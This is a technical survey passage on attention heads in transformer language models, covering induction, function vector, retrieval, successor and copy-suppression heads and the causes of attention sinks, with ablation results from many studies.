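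Part of their case was that induction heads can do more than copy. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed their test on random tokens also attended to the matching next word across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in a made-up classification task. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) later distinguished heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. The concept heads were responsible for tasks such as translating words, while the token heads were vital for repeating nonsense. When the researchers ablated the token heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. A result about token-copying heads therefore doesn't necessarily apply to everything that resembles induction.

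### Function vector heads

Researchers often use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, where the prompt gives some examples of a task, such as words paired with their antonyms, and then a new word for the model to pair with its antonym. Copying the token that followed an earlier match won't help much if the answer isn't in the prompt.

A function vector is an internal vector that represents a task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* gives the example of an antonym vector, which can make a model produce antonyms when added, even if the prompt has no examples of them. Function vector heads are those whose outputs make up such vectors. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified them with a form of activation patching. They averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task, then shuffled the answers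 in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. If a head carries task information, inserting its average output into a run on the shuffled prompt raises the probability of the correct answer. The size of the increase is the head's function vector score.

A head with a high score doesn't always help. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads in three Pythia models by their sensitivity to the example labels, and found that some worked against the correct answer.

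Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5–15%. The scores were still correlated, and the top function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. An ordinary ablation of induction heads can therefore remove task information too. To limit this, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function vector heads when ablating induction heads, and vice versa.

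Researchers ablated between 1% and 20% of heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with 10 examples per prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads hurt it substantially. In the smallest model, ablating either type had similar effects. The two types are not fully separate, since an induction head ranked just outside the top 2% of function vector heads can still do some of their job, and vice versa.

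The result was the opposite on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, $L_{50} - L_{500}$. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. The two studies therefore seem to contradict each other mostly because they measured different things.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split in 3-billion-parameter models. They also plotted the damage at each position after ablating 9% of heads. The harm from removing induction heads grew with token position, while the harm from removing function vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens. In the standard model, function vector heads mattered more even for late tokens. The difference in loss between tokens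 50 and 500 hides this, because an ablation that raises both losses equally leaves the difference unchanged. A small effect on the difference is therefore weak evidence that a head contributes little to using context. In two other models, one that duplicated layers during training and one that reused a block of layers, induction heads overtook function vector heads at later positions, so the balance between them depends partly on the architecture.

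### Are induction heads a necessary stage?

Even if induction heads matter less in a finished model, they might be necessary during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores earlier, but none changed from function vector heads to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more effective function vector mechanism.

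Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model with less pressure to learn copying. The model received no training signal from tokens it could have predicted by repeating an earlier pair. These tokens made up 31.7% of the data. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normal model's, and only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the induction test, compared with 12 in the normal model. Ignoring the same number of random tokens had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 steps.

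The model still learned few-shot tasks that require a new answer, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries and capitals. Across 34 tasks it scored 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When no example in the prompt had the correct answer as its label, it scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the normal model. Function vector heads still developed. $L_{50} - L_{500}$ got worse over training and never showed the usual jump, so the jump seems to reflect mostly copying.

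This is strong evidence against the idea that few-shot learning needs the abrupt formation of many induction heads. Weaker or more gradual induction could still play a role, because some copying remained. The main comparison also used one training run per condition, and accuracy was low for both models.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, ran the reverse experiment, encouraging induction by mixing short copying exercises into the ordinary text used to train models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. A typical exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. The exercises were frequent at first and faded out over training, and all models of a given size used the same amount of compute. With the exercises, induction heads appeared in earlier layers at the two smaller sizes, but few-shot results barely changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained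 only on ordinary text had the stronger early induction heads and did best on 19 few-shot tasks of the kind used to study function vectors.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, which in models this small means one head per layer. The table gives the relative change in the average score on those tasks, next to the effect of removing as many random heads:

| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads | Ordinary text: random heads | With copying exercises: induction heads | With copying exercises: random heads |
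|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on ordinary text depended more on their top induction heads at every size. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises produced redundant heads that can substitute for one another. Whether or not this is the reason, a head's induction score is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. The smallest model's results are noisy, since removing random heads improved its score by 17%. The exercises also replaced some ordinary text, and the models trained on them were slightly worse at predicting text in general, which could explain part of the difference in few-shot performance.

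These drops seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot accuracy. But Sabry and Belz did not exclude function vector heads from removal, so some of the heads they removed may have been both induction and function vector heads. Their models were also small, and some of their tasks require choosing an item from the prompt, where copying helps directly.

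Models may also form fewer induction heads if another component does the copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. In a test on random sequences of length 128, these models had 4 induction heads outside that component, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better.

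## What jobs do heads do in trained language models?

Researchers usually find a type of head by designing a test for it, as they did with induction heads. Such tests don't show what the other heads do. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B as the model processed ordinary prose.

### A census of one model

Oskin recorded where each head attended from 102,400 positions in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens, taken from four novels. He sorted the attention into twelve operations by where the attended token was, for example directly before the current token or right after an earlier occurrence of it. He left out attention sinks, which are tokens that take much of a head's attention but contribute little content. These sinks held about 60% of the total weight. The table groups his results for the remaining attention. Attention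 to distant function words matches none of the twelve operations.

| Where the attention went | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, quotes and brackets | 5.8% |
| The token after an earlier occurrence of the current token (induction) | 3.4% |
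| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it (copying) | 2.5% |

Halfway through a passage, more than 90% of the visible tokens are over 64 tokens back, so the heads strongly favoured nearby text.

Induction and copying received only about 6% of the attention, but a small share can still matter for predictions. Oskin turned groups of heads into simple rules for guessing the model's next token, such as finding the earlier occurrence of the current token that the heads attended to and copying the token after it. Rules based on attention to the previous token added at most 0.08 percentage points to a baseline's agreement with the model. A rule based on 16 heads that attend to distant occurrences of the current token added about 1.6 points. Always copying from the latest occurrence added only 0.6 to 0.7 points, so these heads do more than find the most recent match. After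 "to pay the", for example, they attended to "to tell the coach" in the scene just before. Local attention may be just as important, because it can build up vectors that later heads use, which a copying rule would not detect.

Few heads specialised in one operation. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of the non-sink attention. These numbers depend partly on how finely the categories divide up the text. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local heads.

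The census covers one model, one genre and passages of 2,048 tokens. Code or legal documents, which repeat themselves more than novels do, might show more induction. It also records only where heads attend, not what they output, and Oskin did not ablate any heads.

### What the named heads match and write

Researchers have given names to heads whose behaviour they could describe more precisely:

| Type of head | Attends to | Writes |
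|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the token just before the current one | information about that token |
| Duplicate-token | an earlier occurrence of the current token | a signal that the token is a repeat |
| Induction | the token after an earlier occurrence | a higher logit for that token |
| Retrieval | a relevant passage, often far back | the passage's content |
| Successor | an item in an ordered sequence | a higher logit for the next item |
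| Copy suppression | an earlier token that the model is about to predict | a lower logit for that token |

Previous-token heads supply the "preceded by" information that induction heads use. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested their effect in Gemma-2 9B on off-by-one addition, where every example in the prompt has an answer one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The model normally picks up the pattern, but ablating the previous-token heads almost completely restored its default behaviour of standard addition. Two pairs among these heads had opposing effects.

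In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) tested for duplicate-token heads with sentences in which a word such as "doctor" appeared twice, once, or once alongside a synonym. In GPT-2 small, three heads in the first two layers put 45–48% of their attention on the first occurrence of a repeated word, and less than 1% on a comparable word when there was no repeat. None of the three was among the 11 previous-token heads or the 16 induction heads that Balogh found in the same model.

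A fourth head passed the original test but failed a stricter one. Balogh fixed the text length at 200 tokens, varied the number of distinct tokens, and checked whether each head still attended to the earlier text from a token that had not appeared before. The fourth head did so every time, so it was attending to earlier text whether or not the token was a repeat. Two of the other heads did so at most 4% of the time. The third did so 63% of the time when the text had five distinct tokens and 100% of the time when it had 50.

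Balogh compared this rise to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that tests whether an item is in a set and gives more false alarms as it fills up. The comparison rests on five data points, and the rise may have a simpler explanation. The rest of the text was padding, so a head that spread its attention evenly would put more of it on the non-padding tokens as their number grew. This would also produce more false alarms if a false alarm meant putting more than 10% of the total attention on those tokens, as in one of Balogh's related tests. Balogh did not test what the heads' OV circuits write. Ablating the heads affected the processing of new tokens as well as repeated ones, so they do more than detect repeats.

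### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads bring information from anywhere in a long text to the position where the model is writing its answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for them with a "needle in a haystack" test. They hid a sentence (the needle) in an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked a question that the model could answer only from that sentence. A head counts as copying a needle token if it attends most strongly to that token just as the model generates the same token. Its retrieval score is

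$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

In models from the Llama 2, Yi, Qwen 1.5 and Mistral families, only about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1. Masking about 50 of the highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. The output stayed fluent but became inaccurate. When the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, one model suggested going to the beach. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, masking retrieval heads also hurt reasoning when the model wrote out its steps, but not when it answered immediately. To write out its reasoning, a model has to keep referring back to the question and its earlier steps.

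*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found similarly large effects in newer models that had to retrieve a record by its place in a list. In a Qwen model, accuracy was 10.9% after zeroing 128 selected heads, compared with 98.1% after zeroing the same number of random heads in each layer. In a Gemma model, accuracy was 44.7% after zeroing eight selected heads, compared with 87.9% for random heads, but results were mixed with fewer than six.

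Such tests have to switch off a head before the attention layer mixes the heads' outputs together. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, showed that it is easy to zero part of the layer's output after mixing instead. On a copying task, none of the top five heads identified this way were in the correct top five. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* avoided this mistake by zeroing the heads' outputs before mixing.

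Wu and colleagues' score counts only literal copying, so it misses heads that retrieve an answer in other words. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) instead ranks heads by how much their output from the needle supports the correct answer. On the NoLiMa benchmark, where the question and the needle share no important words, ablating the top heads sharply reduced performance in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models. Ablating heads from the bottom of the ranking did about as little harm as ablating random heads, even though their effects on the answer's logit were as large as those of the top heads, so the size of these effects alone doesn't explain the drop. In three of six models, ablating the heads ranked highest by this method did more damage than ablating those ranked highest by attention alone, but in the largest Gemma model it did less damage when many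 heads were ablated.

### Finding distant text by word or by description

A model can have non-literal retrieval heads and still find distant passages less easily by meaning than by wording. Oskin hid a seven-digit code next to a keyword, along with three similar decoys, then asked for the code either by its keyword or by a description that shared no content words with the passage. The table shows the share of correct answers when the description prompts included one worked example. "Far back" means 32,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 128,000 for the Llama models.

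| Model | Described, 1,000 tokens back | Described, far back | Named by keyword, far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 7% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 9% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 0% | 94% |

All three models answered well when the passage was close, so they could interpret the descriptions. The larger model kept this ability over a longer distance, with 75% correct at 20,000 tokens, but lost it completely at 128,000. At that distance, the model would not find a passage about "the cat" when asked about "the pet", although it usually would when asked about "the cat".

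Distance alone does not explain the failure. Oskin edited Mistral-7B's stored keys so that the passage appeared close to the question, within the range of positions the model had trained on. The model then found 24 of 25 codes when given the keyword, but only one when given a description. Letting the model first write down what the description referred to was more effective, raising Mistral-7B's score from 9 to 56 out of 81 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 13 to 61. Once the right word is in the recent text, heads can match it against the distant passage.

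These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. The test also included decoys in the same format, so it was harder than finding the only relevant passage in a document. But the drop is too large to come from small differences between the texts, and the 70-billion-parameter model was tested on the same type of filler text at every distance.

### Successor heads

When a successor head attends to an item in an ordered sequence, such as "Monday", it raises the logit of the next item, "Tuesday", instead of copying the original. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found these heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

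They identified these heads from the weights. For each token in eight sequences of numbers, days, months and letters, they computed its embedding, passed it through the first MLP, and then applied the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. A head passes the test on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of the tokens.

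One head can handle several sequences because the model partly separates an item's place in its sequence from the type of sequence. Gould and colleagues found ten features that correspond to last digits. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "second" and "February". When they took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head also has a general bias towards larger numbers that these features don't explain.

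The researchers removed the direct effect of Pythia-1.4B's strongest successor head on predictions in 128 passages to see what such a head does in ordinary text. Succession was the head's most common job and accounted for 38% of its total benefit to the model. The head also helped to complete acronyms, copy earlier tokens and predict larger numbers, while 29% of the benefit fitted none of these categories.

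### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for a head with one main job, found in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head's query represents this predicted token and matches the key at the earlier "love". Its OV circuit then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

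The weights support this account. For 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, a query built from the predicted token matched that token's own key best. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token put its own logit among the ten that fell most.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. They kept only its attention to tokens that the model was already predicting, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. To measure what was lost, they used KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

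$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average divergence from the normal model's predictions. The result was 76.9% on web text similar to GPT-2's training data. This is much stronger evidence than success on one artificial task, but it covers only one head in a small model from 2019.

Copy suppression can also make other heads look less important than they are. If researchers ablate a head that copies a name, the suppression head has less to suppress, which partly makes up for the loss. This effect is called self-repair. In a task where the model had to complete sentences with the right name, two suppression heads accounted for 39% of it.

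### Heads in logical reasoning

The roles so far mostly concern single tokens. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for roles in short logic problems, such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". They described three types of head:

- Splitting heads attend to the commas that separate parts of the problem.
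- Transmission heads move information within a part towards its last token.
- Fact-retrieval heads attend from the expression or the question back to the words "True" and "False".

The numbers of heads varied with the model and with whether the facts came before or after the expression:

| Model | Facts first: splitting / transmission / fact-retrieval | Expression first: splitting / transmission / fact-retrieval |
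|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66 / 129 / 175 | 116 / 114 / 167 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87 / 169 / 217 | 170 / 142 / 200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 119 / 106 / 98 | 139 / 146 / 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 118 / 99 / 97 | 123 / 109 / 75 |

Chen and colleagues measured how ablating heads changed the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, ablating eight fact-retrieval heads lowered this difference by 0.24, eight transmission heads by 0.34 and eight splitting heads by 0.09. Ablating eight random heads raised it by 0.02. Ablating 64 heads of each of the three types lowered it by 0.74, 0.72 and 0.39, respectively.

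The comparison with random heads is weaker evidence for the three labels than it seems. Chen and colleagues first selected heads whose ablation hurt the answer, then gave each one the label that best fit its attention pattern. The random heads came from outside this group, so they were likely to matter less whatever the labels meant. The differences between the three types are more informative, and in Qwen3 they suggest that splitting heads matter less than the other two types.

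The roles were less distinct in the other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, with the facts first, ablation lowered accuracy from about 60% to 55%, and the type and number of heads removed made little difference. In Mistral-7B, ablating random heads also did severe damage. All four models have similar attention patterns, but there is good evidence only in Qwen3 that the types of heads have separate functions.

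### Does each head have one job?

A head can attend to many kinds of token and still produce output related to one topic, so the diffuse attention in Oskin's census doesn't rule out specialised heads. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) examined the outputs of heads in the same model, Mistral-7B, and found some whose outputs mostly pointed in directions associated with months, numbers or nationalities. Reversing the sign of the outputs of eight heads associated with country names noticeably reduced performance on questions whose answer was a country, with a smaller effect on other questions. Reversing the outputs of random heads had no significant effect.

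Other studies suggest that narrow tests make heads look more specialized than they are. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten most prominent features in the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and warned that a head with several jobs can appear to have only its most prominent one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles from attention patterns on the task it studied, because a head's role depends on the type of input. Even within that task, only 77–87% of heads kept the same label when the researchers drew new examples.

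Ablation can show whether two jobs use different heads. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, trained classifiers to find the heads most associated with eight functions, including retrieving information from the prompt and recalling knowledge from training. They masked one group at a time and measured how often the output stayed close to the original:

| Masked heads | Llama-3.1-8B: retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B: recall | Qwen3-8B: retrieval | Qwen3-8B: recall |
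|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% | 83.8% | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Recall heads | 75.3% | 38.4% | 71.2% | 30.3% |

In Qwen3-8B, each group of heads mattered mainly for its own function, but in Llama-3.1-8B, masking the retrieval heads hurt recall even more than masking the recall heads did. The split that Feucht and colleagues found between token and concept induction heads was less clear in OLMo-2-7B, where ablating concept heads also damaged the copying of nonsense tokens.

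Retrieval heads are the most stable type in practice. Wu and colleagues found that models derived from the same base model had retrieval scores that correlated above 0.8. In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) identified retrieval heads in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models using a single long text. They let only 15% of heads read the full context and restricted the others to the most recent 8,192 tokens and four sink tokens. After about 600 steps of extra training, the models were nearly as accurate as before the restriction. This training might have moved some retrieval into the permitted heads, so the result does not prove that the others originally had no long-range role.

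Zhou and colleagues describe retrieval behaviour as largely independent of the input. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the active heads change from one generated token to the next and extend well beyond a fixed top 20. The two findings are compatible if a fairly stable group of heads can retrieve but only some do at any moment. Wu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B, where 12 heads took part in retrieval in every context they tried and the rest only in some.

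A head's role can change during training. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that heads specialised for particular facts often became inactive or took on more general roles, while other heads became specialised. The same role can also appear in a different place when a model is retrained from a different random start. In small Pythia models, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads formed at consistent times but in varying places. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads in the middle layers differed most between retrained models, while the residual stream was much more consistent. Different arrangements of heads may therefore produce similar overall results.

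## Why does so much attention go to the first token?

Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. An induction head that finds no earlier match still has to put its weight somewhere. Most of it usually goes to the first token, which in many models is a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that stands for no text. In a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to this token, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

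### How a sink switches a head off

Attention to a sink does little if the sink's value vector is close to zero. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, work out the effect on the head's output. With the sink at position 1,

$$\text{head}_i \approx (1-\alpha_{i1}) \sum_{j=2}^{i} \tilde\alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ are the weights the head would have if the first token were missing. The factor $1-\alpha_{i1}$ therefore acts as a gate. It scales the whole output without changing the balance among the other tokens. It is also a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, of the difference between the other tokens' combined score and the sink's:

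$$1-\alpha_{i1} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j=2}^{i} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{i1}\Big)$$

In the earlier example, three tokens had values 9, 3 and 0 and scores 2, 0 and 0, and the output was 7.40. Adding a sink with value 0 and score 5 gives the sink 94% of the weight and reduces the output to 0.44. If a much better match then raises the top score to 10, the sink's share falls to 0.7% and the output rises to 8.94. The sink's share also depends on the length of the text. A thousand irrelevant tokens with a score of 0 leave the same sink with only 13% of the weight, so a head needs a higher sink score to keep most of the weight on the sink in long texts.

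Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token. In their example, the BOS token had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest.

Fu and colleagues found that first-token values are also near zero in several other models, and setting them to exactly zero barely reduced performance. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key is small too. Its score is still high because the key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

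### Sinks in Mistral-7B

Oskin's census of Mistral-7B found that sinks held about 60% of all attention, with 84% at layer 2 and 35–39% at layers 0 and 13. He defined sinks broadly, as the BOS token, the first 64 positions of each passage, newlines, and any token that took more than 5% of the passage's attention. The total covers much more than the first token, and may include some tokens that heads attended to for their content.

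A head is almost entirely off at a position when it puts at least 90% of its attention weight on sinks. The median head did this at only 3.8% of positions, though a quarter of heads did it at 22.6% or more.

Oskin also took the weight that a head gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. At the two layers he reports, 0 and 8, this did more harm than zeroing the head's output. The recent tokens have ordinary values, so the head was now adding their average to the residual stream whether or not it was relevant. This is good evidence that sinks are useful for keeping weight off other tokens, at least in those layers.

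### Why the first position?

Because of the causal mask, the first token's attention output comes from a single value vector, its own, while later tokens get a mixture of several. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested whether this matters by forcing the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer. They used texts without a BOS token and counted the heads that gave position 16 an average weight above 0.3:

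| Model | Heads with a sink at position 16, normally | After forcing self-attention there |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Changing the rotary position of the first token's key, by contrast, did not substantially weaken the sink in any of the five models.

The BOS token has an effect apart from its position. When Kiya and colleagues swapped it with the token at position 16, between 43% and 76% of heads in three models had a sink at position 16. The two Llama models also kept a strong sink at the first position, but in Mistral-7B the share of heads with a first-position sink fell from 98% to 17%.

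Forced self-attention also produced massive activations, extremely large entries in the residual stream that often accompany sinks. Oskin found that at layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the stream vector at BOS was 614 times as large as the median token's and the vector at the first newline was 712 times as large, while the vectors at later newlines were of ordinary size.

Barbero and colleagues argue that models benefit from having many heads off because repeated averaging would otherwise make the vectors at different positions too similar. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further to other positions without the BOS token than with it. Removing the token also puts the model in unusual conditions, so some of the extra spread could come from general disruption. Their account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer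 texts, and they found both.

### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a softmax transformer can't do one simple task without a sink. Each input starts with a BOS token and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all the tokens so far except BOS, and everywhere else it has to output zero.

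The theorem applies to a single softmax head with no MLP. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if the model's worst error on the task is small enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the head gives BOS at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight at every position except the trigger.

The main steps of the proof are:

1. BOS can attend only to itself, and the output there has to be zero, so its value must be close to zero.
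2. An ordinary token right after BOS can attend to BOS or to itself. The value of BOS can't cancel the token's own value, so either the token's weight on itself or its value must be close to zero. This carries over to longer texts because adding tokens can only lower a softmax weight.
3. The values of ordinary tokens can't all be close to zero, because the head needs them to compute the average at the trigger. The weights must be close to zero instead, which leaves only BOS.

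ReLU attention replaces the exponential with $\max(0, s_{ij})$ and divides by the number of visible tokens other than BOS, so the weights don't have to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU head that does the task perfectly without attending to BOS. As predicted, trained models developed strong sinks under softmax and none under ReLU.

The proof assumes that every token has a marker identifying it as BOS, trigger or ordinary, that the content of ordinary tokens is random and continuous, and that BOS has no content. For models with several layers, it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head put almost no attention on BOS. The theorem explains why softmax models would develop sinks, but it doesn't show that real models need as much sink attention as they have.

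Softmax may not be the only cause of such patterns. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar one in Mamba, which has no softmax attention. It used attention-like weights derived from the model's computations and found that the first token's sink score rose with depth. Ran-Milo had listed Mamba-based models among those without sinks.

### Doing nothing or broadcasting

A sink with a large value vector could instead broadcast information to the whole sequence, because every position that attends to it would receive roughly the same vector. The attention pattern would look the same as that of a head doing nothing.

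Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish the two cases by the size of the sink's value and by how the head's output varies across positions. They then checked the difference by intervening on vision transformers, which process patches of an image in place of words:

| Test | Sink does nothing | Sink broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the sink's value | close to zero | similar to other tokens' |
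| Head's output across positions | close to zero | nearly the same vector, scaled (rank about 1) |
| Set the sink's value to zero | little effect | large effect |
| Give the sink an ordinary token's value | large effect | large effect |
| Remove attention to the sink | large effect | large effect |

The size of the value is informative because a head that attends almost entirely to one token has little else to cancel that token's value with. If every position gives the sink at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight, no output is longer than $\delta$ and no value is longer than $V$, then

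$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V = 1$, the sink's value can be at most 0.16 long.

Both kinds of sink appeared in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. Sinks that do nothing were mostly in the early and middle layers, and broadcasting sinks were mostly in the deeper ones. Replacing a broadcasting sink's value with one from another image had a fairly small effect. Most of what these sinks broadcast was therefore the same for every image, and closer to a learned constant than to a summary of the image.

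In a language model with a causal mask, a first-token sink can't summarise the text, because its vector depends only on the first token. If that token is BOS, the vector is the same in every text. A sink that broadcasts information about the text would have to come later, for example at a newline. Models that combine images and text also have sinks at image patches. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that sinks in these models encode structured global information.

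### Other ways to switch a head off

If heads use sinks mainly to switch off, giving them another way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate computed from the current position's stream:

$$\text{head}_i' = \text{head}_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_\theta)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $W_\theta$ is learned. They trained 15-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens with several versions of the gate. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

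| Gate | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On each entry of the head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values, before mixing | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate in the last row can't go below 0.5, so it can't switch a head off, and the sink remained almost as strong as without a gate. A gate on the values depends on the attended token, so it can't switch a head off for one query and leave it on for another. It reduced the sink by only about a third, even though it cut the average peak activation from 1,053 to 125. Sinks can therefore persist without massive activations.

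Removing the sink doesn't account for all the improvement in perplexity. The gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 achieved almost half of the best gate's improvement with the sink nearly intact. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinearity, which comes between the value and output matrices. Sinks seemed to do little harm on texts of the length used in training. At 32,000 tokens, smaller models scored 79.8 with the gate and 79.5 without it on RULER, a long-context benchmark. After the researchers extended the models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the scores at that length were 58.8 with the gate and 31.7 without it.

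Two later studies had different results. In a vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found that gating eliminated the sinks that do nothing, but it raised the number of broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, found that gating did not reproduce the published effect in models of about one million parameters, but changing the training objective removed almost all of the sink. This is weak evidence about large models, but it suggests that sinks also depend on the training objective.

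OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learnable sink instead. Each head has an extra learned score $b$ in the denominator of the softmax, with no value attached:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

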